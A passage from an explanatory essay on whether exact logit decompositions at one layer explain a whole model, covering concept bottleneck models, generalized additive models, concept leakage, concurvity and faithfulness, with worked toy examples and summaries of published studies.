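# Exact attribution at one layer and whether it explains the whole model

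## What an exact decomposition is, and what it leaves open

Most neural networks that classify images or predict text have a large part, the backbone, and a small part, a linear layer. The backbone turns the input into a list of numbers. The linear layer multiplies those numbers by weights and adds up the products to give one score, or logit, for each possible output, such as each bird species or each word that could come next. A fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities. The list of numbers that a network holds at one layer is its hidden state at that layer. A language model has a separate hidden state for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

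Since the last step is a sum, anyone with access to the network can split a logit into the terms of that sum. Write $h$ for the hidden state that enters the linear layer and $w$ for the weights of one output. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

$$\ell = w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n .$$

Each product $w_k h_k$ is the contribution of entry $k$ to the logit. The contributions form an exact decomposition because they add up to the logit with no approximation error. Practically every network has such a decomposition, but it is of little use by itself because nobody knows what an individual entry stands for.

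A decomposition is easier to understand when its entries have names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first compute an activation for each of a set of human-chosen concepts and then predict from those activations alone. Their bird classifier had 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer that used them to choose among 200 species. Each logit therefore splits into contributions from concepts that a birdwatcher could recognise. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, list these contributions beside individual images, multiplying each concept's score by its weight towards the class. The list is exact and readable, but it covers only the last layer and doesn't explain how the backbone produces the concept activations.

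### Two bird classifiers with one explanation

The difficulty appears even in a toy classifier with two concepts. Given a photo of a cormorant on a lake, its backbone outputs an activation of 0.8 for "black wing" and 0.3 for "long beak". The weights towards "cormorant" are 2 and 1, so the contributions are 1.6 and 0.3, and the logit is 1.9. Someone who asks why the model favours "cormorant" learns that "black wing" contributed 1.6 of the 1.9.

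Now suppose two different backbones produce exactly these activations on this photo. The "black wing" activation depends on the pixels of the wing in the wing backbone, but on the water behind the bird in the water backbone, because black-winged birds in the training photos were nearly always on water. If we paste the same bird onto a meadow, only the water backbone's activation drops.

| Photo and backbone | "Black wing" | "Long beak" | Contributions | Logit |
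|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, either backbone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 + 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Meadow, wing backbone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 + 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Meadow, water backbone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.5 |

On the lake photo, the two classifiers have the same activations, weights and contributions, so nobody can tell them apart from the list. They differ in how each backbone arrived at 0.8, which shows up only when someone changes the picture.

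Backbones like the second one are not unusual. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that if wings always appear against a blue background in the training photos, a detector may use the background as evidence for "wings", even when it was trained with concept labels. Testing the detector on new photos may not reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues note that if the test photos have the same skew, a model that learned the wrong cue still scores high on concept accuracy.

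Waterbirds is a standard dataset for this problem and one of the benchmarks in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025). It combines photos of birds with scenes of water or land so that background and label are correlated, and its test set includes mismatched pairs. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), a linear concept model for Waterbirds had some concepts for the bird and some for the background. Deleting the weights of the background concepts without retraining left a trivial predictor, apparently because the model relied so heavily on the correlation between aquatic scenery and waterbirds. A reader of that model's contributions could have spotted the problem, because the background concepts were listed separately. In the toy classifier, the water's contribution is listed as "black wing", so the list shows no sign of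 the problem.

### Any labels will do

"Black wing" was at least a reasonable guess at what the number meant. The algebra doesn't need even that. Take any directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ (vectors of the same length as $h$) and any coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and define a remainder $r$ by subtraction:

$$r = h - \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad h = \sum_i a_i d_i + r .$$

Taking the product of both sides with the output's weights gives

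$$\ell = w \cdot h = \sum_i a_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot r .$$

Direction $i$ contributes $a_i (w \cdot d_i)$, the remainder contributes $w \cdot r$, and these contributions sum exactly to the logit. This holds for any choice of directions, coefficients and names.

For example, let $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 2)$, so the logit is 5. If we give the direction $(1, 1)$ a coefficient of 2, it contributes 6 and the remainder, $(1, -1)$, contributes $-1$. If we use a coefficient of 10 instead, the direction contributes 30 and the remainder contributes $-25$. The sum is 5 in both cases, whatever label we give the direction.

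A small remainder rules out the silliest choices, such as the coefficient of 10, but not meaningless decompositions in general. If $h$ has $n$ entries, then $n$ directions drawn at random almost surely form a basis, so some set of coefficients makes the remainder exactly zero. Fewer directions are often enough, because the hidden states of trained networks tend to occupy only part of the available space. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the hidden states fill only an $m$-dimensional subspace, about $m$ random, meaningless "concepts" are enough to rebuild the hidden state and the network's original prediction. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a common image benchmark, classifiers built on random concepts performed about as well as classifiers with the same number of meaningful ones.

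Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a related test on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one meaningful feature. On artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, the trained dictionaries accounted for 71% of the variance, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. Using hidden states from real models, chiefly Google's Gemma-2-2B, the team then compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with baselines whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of targeted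 edits, against 0.72.

That result is weaker than it may sound, because one of the baselines let each direction drift until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. The experiment still undercuts the usual scores, including good reconstruction, as evidence that trained directions are meaningful, but it doesn't prove that the directions are meaningless.

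An exact decomposition is one whose terms add up to the logit. Whether it is informative depends above all on whether the number called "black wing" goes up and down with black wings, which addition can't check. It also depends on how much of the logit is in the remainder. In the toy classifier, only the two concepts feed the last layer, so the remainder is zero, but the explanation can still mislead.

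### Faithfulness and interventions

An explanation can be convincing without being correct, and the usual word for this correctness is faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use it to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. They also want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, because an explanation simplifies and so always loses something.

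Under this definition, whether the list is faithful for the toy classifiers depends on where the process begins. From activations to logit, the list is perfectly faithful for both, because each classifier computes the logit by adding the listed terms. From photo to logit, "the black wing supplied 1.6" is a fair summary of the wing backbone but false of the water backbone.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) sets separate conditions for these two things. One is that the input carries no further information about the prediction once the concept values are known, and both classifiers meet it. Another is that the translation from the model's variable to the human word must be sound, meaning roughly that the two must apply to the same objects. The water backbone fails this second condition. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language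 Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has a looser standard, which calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The water backbone would meet that standard, because "black wing" lies on the path in both classifiers.

Telling the backbones apart requires an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal value and observing the output. The choice of value matters. Setting "black wing" to zero lowers the logit from 1.9 to 0.3 in both classifiers, so that edit doesn't distinguish them. Koh and colleagues state that such edits concern the concept's value within the model, not the concept in reality.

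Such edits are still useful. De Santis and colleagues show a skin lesion that their model wrongly labelled a basal cell carcinoma. The concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" contributed to that label, and setting it to zero corrects the label. But the edit is made downstream of the backbone, so it doesn't explain why the model detected nests that weren't there. The team lists this as a limitation of all such models: "the final layer is interpretable, but the concept prediction remains a black-box". For the birds, intervening on the background settles the question.

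*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two further terms from the study of causation. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything after that component can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter holds all other values at their original values, so that the component affects the output only through the direct path between them. A contribution in an exact decomposition is a direct effect, the amount the logit would lose if that one term were removed.

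In the toy classifiers, nothing lies between an activation and the logit, so the direct and total effects of zeroing "black wing" are both $-1.6$. Changing the background from a lake to a meadow has no direct effect in either classifier, because the logit cannot change when the activations are held fixed, but it has a total effect of $-1.4$ in the classifier with the water backbone.

A component's direct effect can also be larger in magnitude than its total effect. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit, and a later component adds nothing unless the first outputs zero, in which case it adds 3. Removing the first component then has a direct effect of $-3$ and a total effect of zero. McGrath and colleagues use a stylised circuit of this kind to interpret their measurements of a language model with 7 billion parameters. For most layers, the direct contribution poorly predicted how the logit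 changed when they replaced the layer's output, partly because later layers compensated.

### Three senses of "local"

People use "local" to mean different things when they describe explanations. Most often, they mean that the explanation concerns one input. De Santis and colleagues use the word this way when they contrast the contributions for one image with the weights that link concepts to classes in general. The sum 1.6 + 0.3 is local in this sense, but the weights 2 and 1 are not, because they are the same for every photo.

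"Local" can also refer to a small neighbourhood of inputs, where the question is how the output would change if the input changed slightly. An exact sum for one input need not answer that question, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a strong version of this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study methods that assign a share of the output to each input feature, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income. The methods must be complete, meaning that the shares add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. They must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's share must depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, satisfy both conditions.

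With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the baseline average of $f$. The function could still be rising, falling or flat at $x$. The theorem extends this to many features. For any attribution value and any behaviour near $x$, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin flip at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output. The two bird classifiers are a small example of this, with concepts in place of input features.

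The result assumes a model class about as rich as neural networks and baseline inputs outside the neighbourhood being explained. For small enough changes, the plain gradient does show how the output responds. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how attribution methods perform on the networks people actually train. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on trained networks, with both tabular and image data, the two methods performed close to random guessing.

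The remaining meaning, that the explanation covers only one layer, matters most for an exact last step. It is independent of the other two. The weights 2 and 1 hold for every photo but describe only the final layer, whereas a gradient taken through the whole network reaches back to the pixels but is reliable only near one photo.

When a large opaque network computes the terms of an exact sum at one layer, how much of the prediction does the sum explain? The answer varies across generalized additive models, concept bottleneck models for images, the language model Steerling-8B, models that select a few words as a rationale, attention weights, the logit lens (which applies a language model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states), and linear accounts of a whole network for one input. These cases differ in how much computation produces the numbers in the sum, and people disagree about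 whether an explanation has to cover that computation.

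## Generalized additive models: when the decomposition reaches the input

The trouble with the bird classifiers lay in the backbone, which turned a photo into a number labelled "black wing". A generalized additive model has no backbone. It applies a separate function to each raw input and adds up the results, so its exact decomposition begins with the data. Gao and colleagues trace the design to a 1986 paper by the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani. The model has the form

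$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome for someone with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, $b$ is a constant and $g$ is a fixed conversion known as the link function. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient dies, $g$ usually turns the probability into log odds, so the right-hand side is a logit. Each $f_i$ is a shape function. It can bend or jump however the training data suggest, but it takes only one input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

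Suppose a hospital estimates the risk of dying from pneumonia from age and body temperature alone, with $b = -2.2$ and these (invented) shape functions:

| Age | $f_1$ | Temperature | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.3 | Below 36 °C | +0.2 |
| 50 to 69 | −0.1 | 36 to 40 °C | −0.1 |
| 70 to 84 | +0.2 | Above 40 °C | +0.9 |
| 85 and over | +0.4 | | |

For an 88-year-old with a temperature of 41 °C, age contributes 0.4 and temperature contributes 0.9. The logit is −0.9, which corresponds to a 29% predicted risk of death. In the same table, a temperature of 38 °C contributes −0.1, which would lower this patient's predicted risk to 13%. A 40-year-old with a normal temperature has a predicted risk of 7%. Seven contributions and a constant determine every prediction.

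Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one patient's contributions alone need not reveal how the risk would change if an input changed. The whole curve $f_2$ does reveal this for its input, and it holds at every age because changing one input changes only that input's term.

### An opaque network with a readable curve

A shape function can be as complex as a neural network. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each input its own network and trained all the networks together. In one version, each network had three hidden layers and more than 6,000 weights. A doctor would learn nothing from reading those weights, but can instead look at a plot of the network's output for every possible input. If the input is age in whole years, from 18 to 106, making the plot takes 89 runs of the network. Agarwal and colleagues call such plots "an exact description of how NAMs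 compute a prediction" and compare each network to a lookup table.

It therefore does no harm here if a component's inner workings are opaque. Two networks with entirely different weights but the same curve would be interchangeable, since the rest of the model receives only the output. This works because the input is a single number with a known meaning. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, more than $10^{30}$, so nobody can tabulate a function of it, let alone of a colour photo or a page of text.

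*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers additive models that sum the output of a deep network on a complex input and the effects of a few ordinary variables. It shows that if the network can reproduce those effects from its own input, the data don't determine how much of them to attribute to the network and how much to the variables. For example, if a model uses a brain scan and the patient's age, and the network can infer age from the scan, the network's output could include some or all of the age effect.

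Restricting each function to one input sometimes reduces accuracy. On a dataset of intensive-care patients, Agarwal and colleagues' additive networks predicted death about as well as unrestricted ones, with scores of 0.830 and 0.832 respectively. On California house prices, the additive networks had a typical error of 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the unrestricted ones. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) attributes the California gap mainly to latitude and longitude, which affect prices jointly. But on three of the six datasets in that paper's main comparison, the best additive model beat an unrestricted network, apparently because the restriction prevented overfitting. Gao and colleagues describe classical additive models as insufficient for complex language tasks.

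### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. However, a less accurate system that learned readable rules had produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

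*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

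Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained an additive model that also had 10 terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranked patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The asthma plot again had a lower value for patients with asthma. A doctor who notices this can set the term to zero or redraw it without changing any other term.

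The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later meeting abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the team believes the 1990s network had also learned such effects for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew this at the time, because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

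The asthma curve shows exactly how the model uses asthma, but it is a poor guide to what asthma does to someone with pneumonia, because the model learned from patients whom hospitals had already treated according to their risk. The plot made the effect visible, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. Other curves reflected how the data were recorded. The heart-rate curve, for example, had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

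Readability also depends on the number of terms. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They couldn't examine all the curves, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's prediction. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the four largest contributions all came from counts of earlier hospital stays.

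### Different curves, equal accuracy

Another additive model trained on the same patients might have had different curves and predicted just as well. The simplest case is a dataset in which two inputs are always equal, say because a clinic recorded the same measurement twice. If the true effect is $2x$, the following models all fit perfectly:

$$2x_1, \qquad 2x_2, \qquad x_1 + x_2, \qquad 5x_1 - 3x_2 .$$

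When both inputs equal 1, every model outputs 2, but the last one assigns a contribution of 5 to the first input and −3 to the second. Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. It arises when some function of one input equals, or nearly equals, a sum of functions of the others. The relationship can be nonlinear. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one input is the absolute value of the other, so the inputs are uncorrelated, but a model can still compute the same contribution from each.

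These four models are different functions. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, they output 2, 0, 1 and 5. Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, so concurvity doesn't make the decomposition less faithful to the model. But the data can't determine which model is right, so a reader who takes the curves as findings about patients or house prices can be badly misled.

Perfect duplicates are rare, but weaker dependence between inputs can cause the same ambiguity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated seven related inputs, three of which directly determined the outcome. A neural additive model with those three inputs had an average error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with the variable from which the simulation had computed it gave an error of 0.539. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so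 accuracy gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

Siems and colleagues propose penalizing correlated contributions during training. In their experiments, the penalty removed most of the correlation with little loss of accuracy, but when two inputs were identical, it pushed the model towards using an arbitrary one of them. Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other nonlinearly. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) measures the importance of groups of inputs instead of ranking inputs individually. Its simulations include an input paired with a slightly noisy copy of itself, and the two learned curves were near inverses of each other.

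The choice of fitting method matters on real data too. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets, and four had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other. On a dataset about criminal reoffending in Broward County, Florida, a model built from smooth curves had a strong effect for race, while a tree-based model that concentrated on the few most informative inputs had almost none, with practically the same accuracy. Chang and colleagues warn that a flat race curve can hide bias, because the model may pick up the same information from correlated inputs.

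They also generated outcomes from an additive model so that they knew the true curves. Each method tended to do best when that method had produced the true curves. Tree-based models put a jump in the blood-pressure curve near 225 even when the true curve was smooth. This somewhat weakens the paper's interpretation of a dip at that point in real hospital data as the effect of doctors starting more aggressive treatment.

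Different fitting methods can also agree. *The Quadrilateral Loss* compared four very different ones on the California data and found strikingly similar curves. A single model's accuracy doesn't show whether another method would produce similar curves, so refitting with another method is a sensible check. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a fast way to put confidence intervals around the curves of one popular tree-based model, but intervals for one fitting method can't rule out the curves of another.

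Curves can also move when a company retrains its model. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured the average squared distance between the old and new curves on car-insurance data. Predictions barely moved when the curves barely moved, but the curves could also move a lot while a customer's prediction stayed nearly the same, because changes in different curves cancelled out. Starting the new model from the old one's predictions reduced the curves' movement considerably. For the tree-based model, it halved the movement in eight of nine tests, usually with less than a 1% loss in fit.

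### Interactions and purification

Adding terms for pairs of inputs makes a model more accurate, and a reader can still view each term as a heat map. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer can't express. But pair terms bring an ambiguity that would remain even if everyone agreed on the model. *SCAN* (2026) gives a compact example:

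$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2).$$

Both sides are the same function, so they give the same output even for inputs far from the training data. Both decompositions are exact, but the separate effect of $x_1$ rises in the left one and falls in the right one.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) resolves this by allowing a pair term to contain only what the separate curves cannot express. For a pair term stored as a table, the algorithm subtracts each row's weighted average from the row and adds it to the curve for that input. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column average is zero. It then moves the average of each curve into the constant in the same way. These steps leave the predictions unchanged and produce the functional ANOVA decomposition, which is unique for a given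 choice of weights.

The weights describe how common each combination of inputs is, and the decomposition depends on them. In the *SCAN* example, suppose the inputs are independent and $x_1$ averages zero. If $x_2$ also averages zero, then $x_1x_2$ is already pure and the separate effect of $x_1$ is $+x_1$. If $x_2$ averages −2, the pure pair term is $x_1(x_2+2)$ and the separate effect is $-x_1$. Whether $x_1$ raises or lowers the same model's output on average therefore depends on the population. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states this dependence explicitly.

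Purification changes only how a function is described, so it can't help choose between functions that fit the data equally well. Kuskova (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, studies this problem in time series models. When inputs depend on each other and cover only part of their possible range, different interaction terms can give the same values on all the observed data but differ elsewhere. Kuskova proves that the terms are identifiable if the data cover enough combinations of input values. This is a condition on the data, so choosing a better network can't satisfy it.

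### When a network supplies the inputs

An additive model is interpretable only if its features are, as Agarwal and colleagues say in a footnote. Several inputs to the pneumonia model, such as fluid around the lungs, were findings from a chest X-ray. Suppose a hospital replaced one of these findings with the output of an image network, $x_i = h(\text{X-ray})$. The curve $f_i$ would still show exactly how the risk score depends on that number. But the X-ray would affect the score through $f_i(h(\text{X-ray}))$, which nobody can plot for every possible X-ray.

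Like the water backbone, the network might respond to the wrong cue, such as the type of scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients, and the curve could look medically sensible anyway. The doctor could still set the term to zero, as with asthma, but would be less likely to notice a reason to. A linear layer on concept activations is an additive model of this kind, with straight lines instead of curves and a backbone that supplies every input.

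## Concept bottleneck models for images

Koh and colleagues write a concept bottleneck model as $f(g(x))$, where the backbone $g$ turns an image $x$ into concept activations and the smaller head $f$ predicts from them. A developer can convert almost any image network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match people's labels for that concept. Only the training images need these labels.

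Training relies on two losses, which are measures of error that the training process tries to reduce. The concept loss compares the activations $g(x)$ with the concept labels $c$. The task loss compares the final prediction with the correct answer $y$. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits the backbone to the concept labels and separately fits the head to predict the answer from the true labels. The head never sees the backbone's activations until someone uses the model.
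- Sequential training fits the backbone in the same way, then fits the head to the activations that the backbone actually produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing $L_{\text{task}}(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}(g(x), c)$. A small $\lambda$ favours the answer over the concepts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary network.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested these models on 11,788 bird photos with 112 concepts and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

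| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The bird models mispredicted only about 3% of individual concepts.

The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that activation and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did best once all ten were correct, because their heads had been trained on true labels. But a joint model with a small $\lambda$ became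 slightly worse when given the true concepts, so its activations evidently represented something other than the concepts they were labelled with. The bird results are somewhat optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge a concept.

### What the linear head guarantees

With a linear head, like the one in the bird models, the logit decomposes exactly into the concepts' contributions. For every image, raising a concept's activation by 0.1 changes the logit by 0.1 times the concept's weight. The knee models used a small three-layer network as their head, so their output doesn't directly decompose into a sum of concept contributions. Replacing that head with a linear one made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why.

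These guarantees apply to the numbers regardless of what the numbers are named. The concept loss ties each number to its name only by training it to match the labels on the training images. A unit can match its label while responding to the wrong part of the image or carrying other information as well.

### Where the backbone looks

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman et al., 2021) used saliency maps to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced each concept prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. Joint and independent models both behaved this way, even on training images where both had predicted the concept correctly.

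This evidence is suggestive at best. It consists of a few example images, with no score for how often the maps missed, and the team acknowledged that saliency methods might be poorly suited to the task. One of the methods they used, Integrated Gradients, was one of the two that performed close to random guessing in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues.

Changing the image gives a more direct answer. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, began with artificial images that had a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of each other, so looking at one position didn't help a model identify the shape at another. Every backbone learned to identify the shapes perfectly. The researchers then searched for the image change that most affected a concept's activation without altering that concept's own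 shape. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activations moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in backbones with seven layers.

That search finds the worst case, with no limit on how strange the altered image looks. A more ordinary change, blacking out the other shapes, had a much smaller effect. It moved a seven-layer model's activations by only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for blacking out the concept's own shape. So the activations depended mostly on the correct shape, although someone could still manipulate them by altering other parts of the image.

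The bird models did worse on this milder test. Blacking out the relevant body part moved a concept's activation by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. With the tail hidden, a model could still predict the tail's colour, apparently from the head and body. Koh and colleagues probably encouraged this by giving every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A backbone that recognises the species from the head can then get the tail right without seeing it. On everyday scenes, where each photo had its own labels for objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider, at 0.144 against 0.095.

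Raman and colleagues also prove that a detector can ignore its own concept and still have a low error rate, if other concepts predict that concept well enough. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the activations more consistent across images with the same true label, but a dataset of real birds can contain only the combinations that exist in nature.

Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48 to 50% for the concept models, which still got only about 7% of concepts wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, and no single background was a reliable cue for it. If all the black-winged birds had been on water, as in the toy example, this protection would have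 disappeared.

### Leakage

Even when a detector looks at the wing, its activation can carry more information than the label. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cormorants and crows, all with black wings, so the label "black wing" can't separate them. A backbone might still output 0.9 for every cormorant and 0.8 for every crow. Both values round to "yes", so its concept accuracy is perfect. A head with a weight of 20 and a constant of −17 then gives cormorants a logit of 1 for "cormorant" and crows a logit of −1, which identifies every bird correctly.

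In the list of contributions, "black wing" contributes 18 for a cormorant and 16 for a crow. The arithmetic is exact, yet a property that both species share appears to distinguish them, which is an example of leakage. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If someone sets both activations to their true value of 1, both birds get a logit of 3, and the model classifies every crow as a cormorant.

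Margeloiu and colleagues found strong signs of this in the knee models. They trained models with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a head that received the true value of the same concept. The head had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single number meant to describe one feature of the knee therefore carried nearly all of the model's information about the grade. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those of the true-value head, and the researchers concluded that independent training might be the only safe option.

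A backbone can leak information about a task without being trained on it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a backbone to detect handwritten fours and fives, using only images of other digits. They then trained a head to decide from those two activations whether each digit was odd or even. Since the answer to both "is it a four?" and "is it a five?" was always no, a head using the true labels could get no more than 50% right, but the model reached 69%.

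This happens because an activation between 0 and 1 reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". For the concept "four", a one and a six are both clearly on the "no" side, but at different distances from the boundary, and the head can use that difference. With many concepts, these small differences reveal most of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues drew 100 random boundaries through the space of images and treated each as a concept. A head given the resulting activations classified digits as odd or even with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network given the pixels.

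Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. They use mutual information, $I(a, b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Entropy, $H(y)$, is the total uncertainty about $y$. If $\hat{c}_i$ is the activation for concept $i$ and $c_i$ is its true label, the concepts-task leakage is

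$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the example with cormorants and crows, the activation removes all the uncertainty about the species and the label removes none, so the score is 1, the maximum. Inter-concept leakage is the corresponding excess between two concepts. Write $S(a, b) = I(a, b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ for the information that two quantities share, scaled by their entropies. Then

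$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\bigr).$$

The score for pairs is positive if, for example, the "black wing" activation gives more information about the "long beak" activation than having black wings gives about having a long beak. Both scores are averages over single concepts or pairs, so they can miss information found only in larger combinations of activations.

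Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that got almost every concept and answer right. They then replaced all the concept activations with the true concept labels. One model did as well as a head trained on those labels, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower. On each of eight datasets, models with more concepts-task leakage tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. The relationship was similar but weaker for inter-concept leakage, and statistically significant on five of the eight datasets.

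The team also found that weak concept supervision increased leakage, as did activations with more room for detail than a yes-or-no label needs. Removing concepts that the task depended on increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the answer was not a linear function of the concepts, using a linear head increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. For instance, a linear head can't represent "exactly one of these two features is present", so training pushes the backbone to compute that combination and pass it on inside an activation. Using a linear head, which makes the contributions add up, can therefore make their names less accurate.

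### Bottlenecks added after training

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent models skip it. A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps an existing backbone frozen and learns a small map from its hidden state to concept activations. The concept labels come either from a different dataset or from a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a text. A language model can also write the list of concepts.

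In many of these models, the map is linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the result the linearity problem. If $h$ is the hidden state, $W_c$ the map to concepts and $W_f$ the head, then

$$\text{logits} = W_f\,(W_c\,h) = (W_f W_c)\,h = W h .$$

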